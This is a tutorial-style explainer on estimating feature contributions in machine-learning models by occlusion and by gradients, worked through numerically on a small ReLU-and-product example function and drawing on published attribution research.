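# Estimating feature contributions by occlusion, gradients and integrated gradients

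## What a feature contribution should measure

Feature attribution splits one output of a machine-learning model among the inputs that produced it. A credit model computes a score from an applicant's income, debts and payment history, an image classifier computes a score for "dog" from pixel values, and a language model computes a score for each possible next word from the words of a prompt. A developer may want to know how much a particular input contributed in order to find a bug, and a doctor may want to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

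Three families of method are simple enough to work through by hand on a small example. Occlusion replaces a feature with a neutral value and reruns the model. Gradient methods take the slope of the output at the input being explained. Integrated gradients average that slope along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Attribution methods often give different results for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical feature rankings. Whether such a difference indicates a mistake depends on what a feature contribution is supposed to measure.

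### Model, feature and baseline

For attribution purposes, a model is a function F that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xn) and returns a single number F(x). Most real models return many numbers, so the analyst picks one or combines a few. A feature is one entry of x, or several entries that the analyst groups together. The partial derivative of F with respect to x_i is the rate at which the output changes when x_i alone changes by a tiny amount, and the gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), is common in neural networks and appears in the example below. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so a network of ReLUs can have flat regions where a small change to an input doesn't change the output.

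Measuring a contribution also requires a comparison. People who blame an icy road for an accident are comparing the drive with the same drive on a dry road. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, applies this idea to networks by using a second input, the baseline x', to represent the absence of the features. The baseline could be an all-black picture for an image, or a word vector of zeros for text.

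*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out that current networks offer no way to remove a feature without retraining. A baseline value therefore has to stand in for the missing feature, but that value is also a legitimate input. A black pixel, for example, can mean that nothing is known about that pixel or that it is actually black. Choosing a good baseline is a separate problem, covered in a later section. Until then, the baseline is zero for every feature.

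### Two differences to match

With F, x and x' in hand, anyone can obtain two kinds of difference exactly, just by running the model.

The total difference, F(x) − F(x'), is the change in output when all the features move from baseline to input, and computing it takes two runs of the model. An attribution satisfies completeness if its contributions add up to the total difference. Sarpong and Commey describe completeness as the closest thing the field has to a universal target. It matters most when people use the score as a quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit features, where every dollar of the premium should have a source. But completeness gives only one equation for n unknown contributions. If three features have to account for a total difference of 3, then (1, 1, 1), (3, 0, 0) and (100, −50, −47) all satisfy completeness.

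Occlusion measures the single-feature difference, which is F(x) minus the value of F when only feature i is set to its baseline value. Measuring it takes one extra run per feature and gives a separate value to check each contribution against.

Ancona and colleagues define a property, Sensitivity-n, that includes both standards as special cases. An attribution has it if, for every set of n features, the contributions in the set add up to the change in output when all n are set to the baseline together. When n = 1, every contribution must equal its single-feature difference, and when n is the total number of features, the property is completeness.

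For a linear function, the differences made by each feature alone add up to the total difference, so the same numbers satisfy both requirements. If F(x) = b + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn, setting x_i to its baseline value x'_i leaves every other term unchanged, so the single-feature difference is w_i(x_i − x'_i). The total difference, F(x) − F(x'), is the sum of these terms because the constant b cancels.

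Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the model predicts $115,000. Removing the first investment lowers the prediction by $105,000, and removing the second lowers it by $10,000. These contributions add up to the whole prediction. The partial derivatives, 1.05 and 10, rank the investments in the opposite order. They are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, but not for explaining where the $115,000 came from. To turn a derivative into a contribution, one has to multiply it by the feature's change from its baseline.

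Some trained networks come close to this case. Ancona and colleagues found that occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and two related methods gave equivalent results on a shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They attributed this to each word contributing independently of its context. For a model like that, the method that needs the least compute is good enough.

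### What interaction does to the two standards

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The product f = x1·x2, which Sarpong and Commey use as their running example, is about the simplest case. At input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the total difference is 1. Setting either x1 or x2 alone to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so the single-feature differences are 1 each and add up to 2.

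No cleverer estimator can repair this. Matching the single-feature differences fixes every entry of the list at (1, 1), and nothing is left over to adjust the sum. Matching the total, say with (½, ½), means missing at least one of the single-feature differences. One can even put a floor under the miss. Call the contributions a1 and a2, and add up the errors for removing the first feature, removing the second, and removing both:

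|1 − a1| + |1 − a2| + |1 − a1 − a2|

The first two terms sum to at least |2 − a1 − a2|, so the whole expression is at least 1. The lists (1, 1) and (½, ½) both reach this minimum, the first with all of the error on the joint removal and the second with the error split equally between the two single removals. The choice between them depends on which question the user has.

Ancona and colleagues make the general point in a proof that links Sensitivity-n for all n to linear models. The two standards can agree without linearity, however. The function x1² + x2² is nonlinear, but at (1, 1) its single-feature differences are 1 and 1 and its total difference is 2, because neither feature's effect depends on the other. Such curvature is still a problem for gradient estimates, which extrapolate a slope.

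*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2023) inserts every subset of the features into an all-zero input and compares the true change in output with the sum of the subset's contributions. For a simple function made of two overlapping products of zero-or-one features, the paper proves a lower bound on the summed error that holds for any choice of one number per feature. The computed bounds grow exponentially with the number of features, partly because the error is summed over all subsets, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The more useful result is that the error can be zero if numbers can be assigned to groups of features, and m groups are enough for a sum of m products.

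### The example function

One function will serve for comparing the estimators number by number:

F(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 2·x2·x3²

The input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). At the input, the ReLU receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and returns 0, so the first part is 1. The second part is 2·1·1² = 2, so F(1, 1, 1) = 3. At the baseline, the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so the first part is 1 − 1 = 0. The second part is also 0, so F(0, 0, 0) = 0. The total difference is 3.

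Each part involves two features and a different kind of interaction. The table shows each part's value as its own two features go from 0 to 1.

| Features at 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), with features x1 and x2 | 2·x2·x3², with features x2 and x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |

In the first part, x1 and x2 are substitutes. Either one alone brings the output to its ceiling of 1, and the other then adds nothing. The design comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses a small network of this kind to show an output that does not change when either input drops to zero. In the second part, x2 and x3 have an effect only together. Squaring x3 makes no difference at the corners, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but it makes the output steeper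 in x3 as x3 grows, which affects any method that relies on slopes. Because x2 appears in both parts, its effect depends on both x1 and x3.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same two patterns among the internal components of language models, as OR gates and AND gates, and stress that the direction of the experiment matters. In a working model, breaking one part of an OR gate has no visible effect because the other part is sufficient, whereas breaking either part of an AND gate has an immediate effect. Starting from a broken model and restoring one part gives the opposite pattern. The single-feature difference always goes in the first direction, removing a feature from the full input, so it gives too little credit to substitutes and counts the joint effect of complements once for each of them.

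The two errors can cancel, so the single-feature differences can add up to the total difference even when the features don't act independently. For example, with all four features at 1 and a zero baseline, the total difference for 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) + c·d is 2. Setting only a or only b to zero changes nothing, while setting only c or only d to zero lowers the output by 1. The single-feature differences are therefore 0, 0, 1 and 1, which also add up to 2. But setting a and b to zero together lowers the output by 1, even though their single-feature differences sum to 0.

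### What to fix before running an estimator

Both standards assume the analyst has already chosen an output, a set of features and a baseline. Changing any of these changes the true differences, regardless of how accurately they are estimated.

A classifier has at least three outputs to explain. The logit is the raw score for a class. The probability is that score converted to the range from 0 to 1, using softmax for many classes or the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for a single yes-or-no logit z. The logit difference is one class's logit minus a rival's.

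Because of this squeezing, the probability can barely change even when the logit changes a lot. Raising a single logit from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 5 to 7 lifts the probability only from 99.3% to 99.9%. The gain shrinks because the derivative of a class's probability y with respect to its own logit is y(1 − y), as Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*. This derivative is 0.25 at y = 0.5 and about 0.01 at y = 0.99. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which the probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. That is a gain of about one percentage point, but the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), rise by about 9.2.

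Shrikumar and colleagues show how explaining the probability instead of the logit can distort contributions. In their example, the logit is x1 + x2, with a zero baseline. At input (50, 0), the probability rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and x1 receives the whole 0.5. At input (100, 100), the probability rises by the same 0.5, but each feature receives 0.25. The contribution of x1 to the logit doubles from 50 to 100 while its contribution to the probability halves, so they recommend explaining the logit.

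For integrated gradients and similar methods, Lerma and Lucas favour using the probability instead. They note that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a feature that raises every class equally can receive a large contribution to one logit without affecting the classification. Their argument is algebraic, and the one benchmark that bears on it, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), found that methods of the integrated-gradients type did better on logits, while plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two. The logit difference avoids the problems with both measures, because a shift common to all logits cancels and the scale has no upper limit, but the analyst has to choose a class to compare against. The choice of measure affects results in practice. In experiments on GPT-2 XL that swapped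 internal activations, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) put the relative weight of the last word-piece of a sentence's subject at 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit difference.

What counts as one feature is also an open choice. A colour pixel is three numbers, and a word in the film-review networks of Ancona and colleagues is 32. For gradient-based methods, they added up the contributions of these numbers; for occlusion, they set all the numbers to zero at once. Merging features never changes the total difference, but it can change the single-feature differences. For example, a and b in the four-feature function above each have a single-feature difference of 0, but if they are merged into one feature, its difference is 1.

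In text, the unit can be a word, a phrase or a whole sentence. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o mini advised a customer who does not eat raw meat against a restaurant whose only dish was steak tartare. With sentences as units, the two sentences containing these facts scored highest, but this did not show whether the model had taken into account that tartare was the *only* dish. After a user split the sentences into phrases, the relevant phrases scored high, and a fidelity measure rose from 0.77 to 0.96. The measure is based on how the output changes as the top-ranked pieces are removed or added. This is a single example with units chosen by hand, and finer units are not always better. In *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces statements in conversations with AI agents back to their sources, sentences worked better than words for scores based on average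 attention, but words worked better for a rival method, AttnTrace.

Changing the baseline can change how credit is divided among the features even when the total stays the same. For the product x1·x2 at (1, 1), the total difference is 1 whether the baseline is (0, 0) or (1, 0). With (1, 0), though, x1 has the same value in the baseline and the input, so all the credit goes to x2. For the example function, the output is F itself, the features are its three variables, and the baseline is (0, 0, 0) unless stated otherwise.

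## Replacing one feature at a time

Occlusion needs nothing beyond the ability to run the model. Once the analyst has chosen an output, a set of features and a baseline, there are three steps:

1. Run the model on the input x and record F(x).
2. For each feature i, set x_i to its baseline value x'_i, leave every other feature alone, and run the model again.
3. Subtract each of these outputs from F(x).

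The result is positive if the feature raised the output relative to the output at the feature's baseline value, and negative if it lowered the output. For the example function, the procedure takes four runs.

| Feature set to 0 | Model input | Output | F(x) minus output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | |
| x1 | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| x2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| x3 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 |

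The contributions are (0, 2, 2). x1 gets 0 because x2 alone keeps the first part of the function at its maximum. x2 and x3 get 2 each because the second part falls from 2 to 0 when either is missing. The contributions add up to 4, but the total difference is 3.

The method goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether an image classifier was locating the object in a picture or just using the surroundings, so they slid a grey square across the picture and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" as long as the ball was visible. In a photo of a car, the strongest internal feature map responded to the text on the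 car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong internal response to part of an image is therefore poor evidence that the output depends on that part.

Language model researchers often call the method ablation or leave-one-out, and many delete a piece of text instead of replacing it. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) compute the log-probability of the model's original response twice, once with the full context and once without one sentence or paragraph. The difference is that passage's score. Keeping the response fixed matters because a newly generated one would differ in ways that can't be reduced to a single number.

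For a deterministic model, occlusion gives the exact change in output from replacing one feature, apart from rounding. Any mistake comes from how people interpret the score, for example when they take x1's score of 0 to mean that x1 plays no role, or conclude that x2 accounts for 2 of the 3 units of output.

### What it costs

For n features, occlusion takes n + 1 forward passes and no gradients, so it also works on models that have no useful gradient, such as decision trees. In principle, it works on models that the analyst can only query, as long as the interface returns a suitable number. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial language-model services typically do not expose the likelihoods that leave-one-out needs, and uses open models such as GPT-2 and Mistral instead.

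Occlusion becomes slow when there are many features. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176, so occluding each pixel separately takes 50,177 runs of the model, including one on the original image. Ancona and colleagues mention that methods of this type can take up to hours to process a single image. By contrast, gradient times input takes one forward and backward pass per example, regardless of the number of features, according to the *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation of Captum, an open-source attribution library.

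Batching makes occlusion faster by running altered inputs in parallel, but it doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Captum's *Feature Ablation* has a setting for how many altered copies of the input go into each call to the model. With 16 features and 8 copies per call, the 16 altered inputs need two calls instead of 16. Memory limits how many copies fit in one call.

In a language model that reads from left to right, the internal results for a given position depend only on the text up to that position. If the analyst removes the tenth sentence, the model can therefore reuse its results for the first nine. Liu and colleagues calculate that this reuse cuts computation by about half on average and leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding. They also approximated the scores by running occlusion on a smaller model from the same family. On a question-answering dataset, the scores from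 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated strongly with those from a 70-billion-parameter model.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) showed that the number of model calls doesn't have to grow with the length of the prompt. Its algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out values from derivatives of the output, including higher-order ones along random directions, and directly removes the few tokens whose estimates are least certain. For a permitted error ε, the number of calls grows as √(log(1/ε))/ε, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the calls. Each call takes more compute than an ordinary forward pass. The guarantee requires a condition the paper calls stability, which roughly means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly as the tokens are gradually masked. Experiments support this condition on Llama-3.2-1B, a small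 model by current standards, but don't establish whether it holds for much larger ones.

### Redundancy and double counting

All these shortcuts estimate the same number, so they can't fix the mismatch between 4 and 3 in the example. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, explain the mismatch by splitting the total difference into independent and joint effects. A feature's independent effect is what it adds when all the other features are at their baseline. The joint effect of a pair is what they add together beyond their independent effects. The joint effect of a larger group also excludes the joint effects of all the smaller groups within it.

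In the example function, the independent effects of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, 1 and 0. Moving x1 and x2 together from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, while their independent effects sum to 2, so their joint effect is −1. Moving x2 and x3 together raises it by 3, while their independent effects sum to 1, so their joint effect is 2. The other joint effects are zero. The independent and joint effects add up to the total difference, 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + 2 = 3.

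Deng and colleagues prove that occlusion gives each feature its independent effect plus the *whole* joint effect of every group it belongs to. For x1 this is 1 − 1 = 0, for x2 it is 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, and for x3 it is 0 + 2 = 2. The joint effect of a group of k features therefore enters the sum k times instead of once, which gives a formula for the error in the sum:

sum of occlusion values − total difference = sum over all groups of (group size − 1) × (joint effect)

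Here the right-hand side is −1 + 2 = 1. In the four-feature function from the previous section, the joint effects are −1 and 1, so they cancel and the sum is correct. The proof uses Taylor series, which don't apply to a ReLU. But computing the effects only requires running the function with some features at their baseline, and the formula holds for any function.

Occlusion therefore undercounts redundant features and overcounts features that reinforce each other. If any one of k features is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, occlusion gives each of them 0 when they are all present. If the output is the product of k features, each equal to 1, occlusion gives each of them 1, for a total of k, although the output is only 1. Deng and colleagues use the example of a classifier that recognizes a study room with the score 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is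 present and 0 otherwise. With all three objects present, the score is 5, but occlusion gives 5 to the book and 2 each to the desk and the lamp, for a total of 9.

Sarpong and Commey describe the limitation in terms of coalitions, sets of features that are present together. Occlusion measures what a feature adds to the full set of other features and ignores all smaller sets, whereas Shapley values, which a later section explains, average over orders of removal. They add that occlusion is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value when the features inside a patch are independent of those outside it. Independence here must mean more than statistical independence, because if the model multiplies two features that are unrelated in the data, occlusion still credits each with the whole product.

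Redundancy is common in text and in systems built on language models. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers teams in which every agent has an identical clone. Leave-one-out fails for these teams because the clone can do the removed agent's work. Leave-one-out can also miss credit when there are no clones. In one case with three agents, the reference attribution was 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0.

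*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) applied leave-one-out to the written reasoning of four language models on two sets of maths problems. At most 8.9% of the steps were critical on their own in any combination of model and problem set, and in one combination none were. The paper concludes that over 90% of steps are individually dispensable. This holds for steps removed one at a time, but it doesn't mean that 90% of the steps could be removed together. If a model works out an intermediate result and later repeats it, removing either step may have no effect even though the answer depends on having one of them.

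Ancona and colleagues found a similar difference in images of handwritten digits. For a picture of a zero, occlusion gave little weight to the empty area inside the digit, while integrated gradients gave it a lot. When they removed pixels one by one in the order of each ranking, following the occlusion ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated-gradients ranking had the larger effect. They explain that a single pixel in the middle matters little while many similar ones remain. In their other tests, too, occlusion values predicted the effect of removing a set of features less well as the set grew. Occlusion is therefore good for finding a few features that matter individually, but not for predicting the effect of removing many.

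### Choosing the size of a group

One way to handle redundancy is to remove larger pieces. Neighbouring pixels in a photo usually carry much of the same information, so removing one may barely change the model's output. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* recommends replacing whole rectangles for this reason. In text, the unit should usually be at least a whole word, because the model can often infer a missing piece of a word from the rest.

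The size of the patch can change the explanation completely. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares of different sizes and computed maps for the image classifier Inception V3. Only the larger squares produced a map that focused on the main subject. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on an image of a cat and a dog and, judging by eye, chose 35 as a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. There is no reason to expect the same width to suit an image with a much smaller relevant object, and a map that looks cleaner isn't necessarily closer to how the model works.

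The analyst also has to choose the stride, the distance the patch moves between runs. For a 224-by-224 image and a patch 32 pixels wide, a stride of 32 gives 49 positions that don't overlap. A stride of 8 gives 625, and a stride of 1 gives 37,249, which requires nearly as many runs as removing single pixels. The stride can't be larger than the patch, or some pixels would never be covered.

When patches overlap, Captum gives each pixel the average difference over all the patches that contain it. This makes the map smoother but also gives credit to pixels that had no effect on the output. Suppose the input is a row of five features, all equal to 1, and the output is simply the third one. With patches two features wide and a stride of 1, the four differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and averaging gives the features scores of (0, ½, 1, ½, 0). With patches three features wide, every patch contains the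 third feature, so all five features get a score of 1. A finer stride increases the number of points on the map but doesn't remove the blur caused by a wide patch.

Even when patches don't overlap, each score applies to the whole patch. Captum assigns a group's full score to every number in the group, so adding up the map over all the pixels would count a four-pixel patch four times. Any sum should therefore use one value per group.

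The example function shows why larger groups don't reliably bring the sum closer to the total difference of 3:

| Groups | Occlusion values | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| x1; x2; x3 | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
| x1 and x2; x3 | 3, 2 | 5 |
| x1; x2 and x3 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| x1 and x3; x2 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

Merging the substitutes x1 and x2 removes the undercounting, but the double counting of x2 and x3 remains, so the sum moves further from 3. Merging x2 and x3 has the opposite effect. Only merging all three gives the right sum, but then the result doesn't distinguish between the features.

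### Removing pairs and larger groups

Removing features together as well as one at a time is more informative. In the example function, removing x1 and x2 together lowers the output by 3, while the separate removals lower it by a total of 0 + 2 = 2. The extra 1 shows the redundancy. Removing x2 and x3 together lowers the output by 2, compared with 2 + 2 = 4 for the separate removals, which shows the double counting. For x1 and x3, the joint drop and the sum of the separate drops are both 2.

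Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, measured this kind of redundancy in ten small transformers trained to sort lists of integers. Ye selected components that had large gradients but little effect on accuracy when removed alone. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them jointly lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint drop as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this overstates the gap because the natural prediction is the sum of the individual drops, not their average. The selection also favoured components with small individual effects. Results varied a lot between networks. In one, removing a single component raised accuracy by 0.5 points on average, while removing them jointly lowered it by 73 points, to zero. In another, the average individual drop was 9 points and the joint drop was 14, less than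 the sum of the drops for two average components. The experiment still shows that removing every component that looks harmless on its own can greatly reduce accuracy.

Testing combinations of features is difficult because there are so many. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Testing pairs may not be enough. If any one of three features is sufficient to produce the same output, removing two of them changes nothing, and their effect shows only when all three are removed. Testing every combination would take 2ⁿ runs.

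Some recent methods avoid this by assuming that only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (2025) masks many different combinations of features and learns from the outputs which groups interact. On long inputs, masking its top-ranked features changed the output more than masking those chosen by any of the methods that ignore interactions. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX can handle around 1,000 features but needs tens of thousands of model runs. ProxySPEX needs fewer because it also assumes that when a large group interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. It reports that the features it finds influence the output over 20% more than those selected one at a time. Both methods can search for interactions when there are too many combinations to list, but they could miss interactions that don't fit their assumptions.

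One way to reduce computation is to start with large groups and look more closely only at those that matter. Liu and colleagues first remove whole paragraphs, keep the ones with the highest scores (perhaps two out of ten), and then remove individual sentences from the shortened text. They justify this with a correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores. This is encouraging for question answering, where a few passages often determine the answer, but there can be large errors in a few paragraphs even when the correlation across many is high.

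This search can handle repetition within a paragraph, because removing the paragraph removes all the copies at once. But if two paragraphs contain the same fact, each may score close to zero, and the search may discard both before it reaches their sentences. It then helps to group passages by content instead of position and, in a single run, remove every passage that states the same fact.

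## Using the gradient at the input

Occlusion runs the model once for every feature. Gradient methods instead use the slope of the output at the input, which a single backward pass computes for all features, so they are fast enough for images with tens of thousands of pixels. But the slope only describes how the output changes close to the input, and the baseline may be far away.

### Rates and changes in output

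People use two gradient-based importance scores. The first is the raw gradient, which consists of the partial derivatives g_i, each measured in units of output per unit of the feature. The second is gradient times difference, which multiplies g_i by d_i = x_i − x'_i, the feature's change from its baseline. This product estimates a change in output and has the same units as the output.

In the investment model of Ancona and colleagues, 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, the gradient and the product of gradient and input rank the investments in opposite orders, as shown in the first section. The gradient ranking also depends on the units. If an analyst records x1 in thousands of dollars, its gradient becomes 1,050 and x1 moves to the top of that ranking, although neither the model nor the money has changed. The product is still $105,000, because the recorded amount falls from 100,000 to 100.

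Saliency maps, the earliest gradient-based explanations, often show the absolute value of the gradient. This discards the sign, so evidence for the output looks the same as evidence against it. Suppose the investment model also had a term −2·x3 for a loan. A loan of $5,000 would lower the final capital by $10,000, but it would have the same absolute score as the second investment, which raises the capital by $10,000. Absolute contributions also can't cancel, so they generally don't add up to the total difference.

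However, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that taking the absolute value of the gradient gave clearer maps for ordinary photos. They suggest this is because the sign depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient for "ball", while a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. In their dataset of handwritten digits, the strokes are always white, so a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class.

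Multiplying the gradient by the difference from a zero baseline always gives a score of 0 to a pixel whose value is 0. If 0 encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, as Smilkov and colleagues point out. They add that the product can look sharper than the gradient just because the original image has sharp edges.

### Procedure and cost

There are three steps:

1. Run the model on the input x, keep the intermediate results, and select the output to explain.
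2. Run a backward pass from that output to obtain the partial derivative for every feature.
3. Multiply each partial derivative by x_i − x'_i.

The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the output. It computes each layer's derivatives once and reuses them for every feature, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of features. For the 224-by-224 image in the previous section, one forward and one backward pass replace 50,177 runs. Potts (2022) gives a course notebook that implements the whole procedure for a zero baseline as a five-line function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library.

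The method uses the baseline x' only in the last step and never runs the model on it. Trying another baseline therefore takes almost no extra computation, but the method uses no information about what the model does there. Checking whether the contributions add up to the total difference takes one more run, on x'.

### Where the error comes from

Ancona and colleagues describe the single-feature difference from occlusion with a zero baseline as x_i times the *average* partial derivative as feature i moves from zero to its actual value while the other features stay fixed. With another baseline, d_i replaces x_i. Gradient times difference uses the partial derivative at the end of that move instead of the average.

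A Taylor expansion shows how much this matters. It approximates a smooth function near a point from its derivatives there. Let H_ii be the second derivative of F with respect to x_i at the input, which measures how fast the slope changes. Moving feature i back to its baseline changes x_i by −d_i, so

F(x with x_i set to x'_i) = F(x) − g_i·d_i + ½·H_ii·d_i² − …

Subtracting both sides from F(x) gives

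single-feature difference = g_i·d_i − ½·H_ii·d_i² + …

The first term is the estimate, and the remaining terms are its error. If the output is linear in x_i from the input value to the baseline value, the remaining terms are zero and the estimate is exact. Otherwise, the estimate is exact only if the slope at the input happens to equal the average slope between those values. Interactions of any kind between x_i and the other features don't affect this, because the other features stay fixed while x_i changes.

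Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, derive the corresponding formula for removing a language model's internal vector for one token (a word or piece of a word). They show that the error is at most half the largest curvature along the path, times the square of the distance moved. Halving the distance therefore halves the first-order estimate but reduces the error bound by a factor of at least four.

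They tested the estimate on eight written solutions to maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. They shrank one token's vector at one layer towards zero and measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer. The median drop stayed within about 10% of the prediction, but this covers only the quarter of cases with the largest effects, and individual errors could still be large. Of the tokens ranked in the top 30% by the gradient estimate, 72% were also in the top 30% by exact removal, compared with 30% expected by chance. That may be good enough for shortening a text, which was their purpose.

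Including the second-derivative term in the estimate often reduces the error. Zhang and Wang (2026) do this for components of language models in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, and a later section covers the method.

### Saturation

The estimate fails completely when the output is flat at the input but not on the way to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output differs by 1, and x, the only feature, accounts for all of that difference. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so both the raw gradient and gradient times difference assign x a contribution of 0.

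Gradients violate an axiom that "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" calls Sensitivity(a). The axiom requires that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. The paper reports that in practice this violation leads gradients to highlight irrelevant features.

Potts ran the same function on the inputs 0 and 2 and got an attribution of 0 for both. This is correct at x = 0 because the input equals the baseline, so there is no difference to explain, even though the slope just above the input is 1. At x = 2, the output differs from the baseline output by 1, but the attribution is still 0 because the slope there is 0.

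The Taylor formula gives no warning here, because every higher derivative at x = 2 is also zero. The same is true of any network made only of linear layers and ReLUs. Its output consists of flat or sloping linear pieces, the second derivative is zero inside each piece, and all the error comes from the kinks between pieces. For a feature that rises from its baseline to its input value,

estimate − single-feature difference = sum over kinks of (change in slope) × (distance from baseline to kink)

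In the example, the slope changes by −1 at a distance of 1 from the baseline, so the estimate is 1 too low. Kinks close to the input cause the largest errors because the estimate uses the new slope for the whole distance from the baseline to the input, while the function has that slope over almost none of it. The estimate is correct when the input is 0.99, but it drops to 0 when the input is 1.01, although the true difference is 1.

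Smooth functions saturate too. Suppose a feature raises a logit from 0 to 5, so the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.993. The slope of the probability at a logit of 5 is about 0.0066, and multiplying by 5 gives an estimate of 0.033 for a true change of 0.493. The opposite error occurs when the input lies on the steep part of the curve. If the feature raises the logit from −6 to 0, the probability rises by just under 0.5, but the slope at 0 is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.5, even though a probability can't change by more than 1. Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids this source of error, though the layers before the logit can also saturate.

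### The gradient row of the example function

At the input (1, 1, 1), the argument of the ReLU in F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 2·x2·x3² is −1, so its slope is 0. The partial derivatives therefore come entirely from the term 2·x2·x3². They are 0 for x1, 2·x3² = 2 for x2, and 4·x2·x3 = 4 for x3.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Single-feature difference | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

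The total difference is 3. The estimates for x1 and x2 match occlusion exactly because the output is linear as each moves from 1 to 0 and the others stay at 1. The output stays at 3 when x1 moves and is 1 + 2·x2 when x2 moves. For x3 the output is 1 + 2·x3², so the estimate is the slope of 4 at x3 = 1, while the true value is the average slope of 2. The Taylor formula accounts for the whole error, since the second derivative is 4 and the correction is ½·4·1² = 2.

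Moving the input closer to the baseline wouldn't help. For any value c of x3, the estimate is 4c·c = 4c², while the single-feature difference is 2c². The error shrinks with c, but the effect shrinks at the same rate, so the estimate is still twice as large as it should be.

The sum exceeds the total difference by 3. Interactions account for 1 of this, as they did for occlusion in the previous section, and the curvature in x3 accounts for the other 2. The 0 for x1 doesn't violate Sensitivity(a), because the input and baseline differ in all three features, and changing x1 alone has no effect.

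The raw gradient is also (0, 2, 4), but it matches the products only because each feature differs from its baseline by 1. If the third feature were a percentage p = 100·x3, its partial derivative would be 0.04 and its difference from the baseline would be 100. The product would still be 4, but ranking by the raw gradient would put the feature far below x2.

The point at which the gradient is taken also matters. Sarpong and Commey call gradient times input the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around the origin, but that expansion would use the gradient *at* the origin. For the example function, that gradient is (1, 1, 0), which matches the independent effects from the previous section, what each feature adds to the baseline on its own. The gradient at the input instead estimates the effect of removing a feature, rather than the effect of adding one, which the gradient at the baseline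 estimates.

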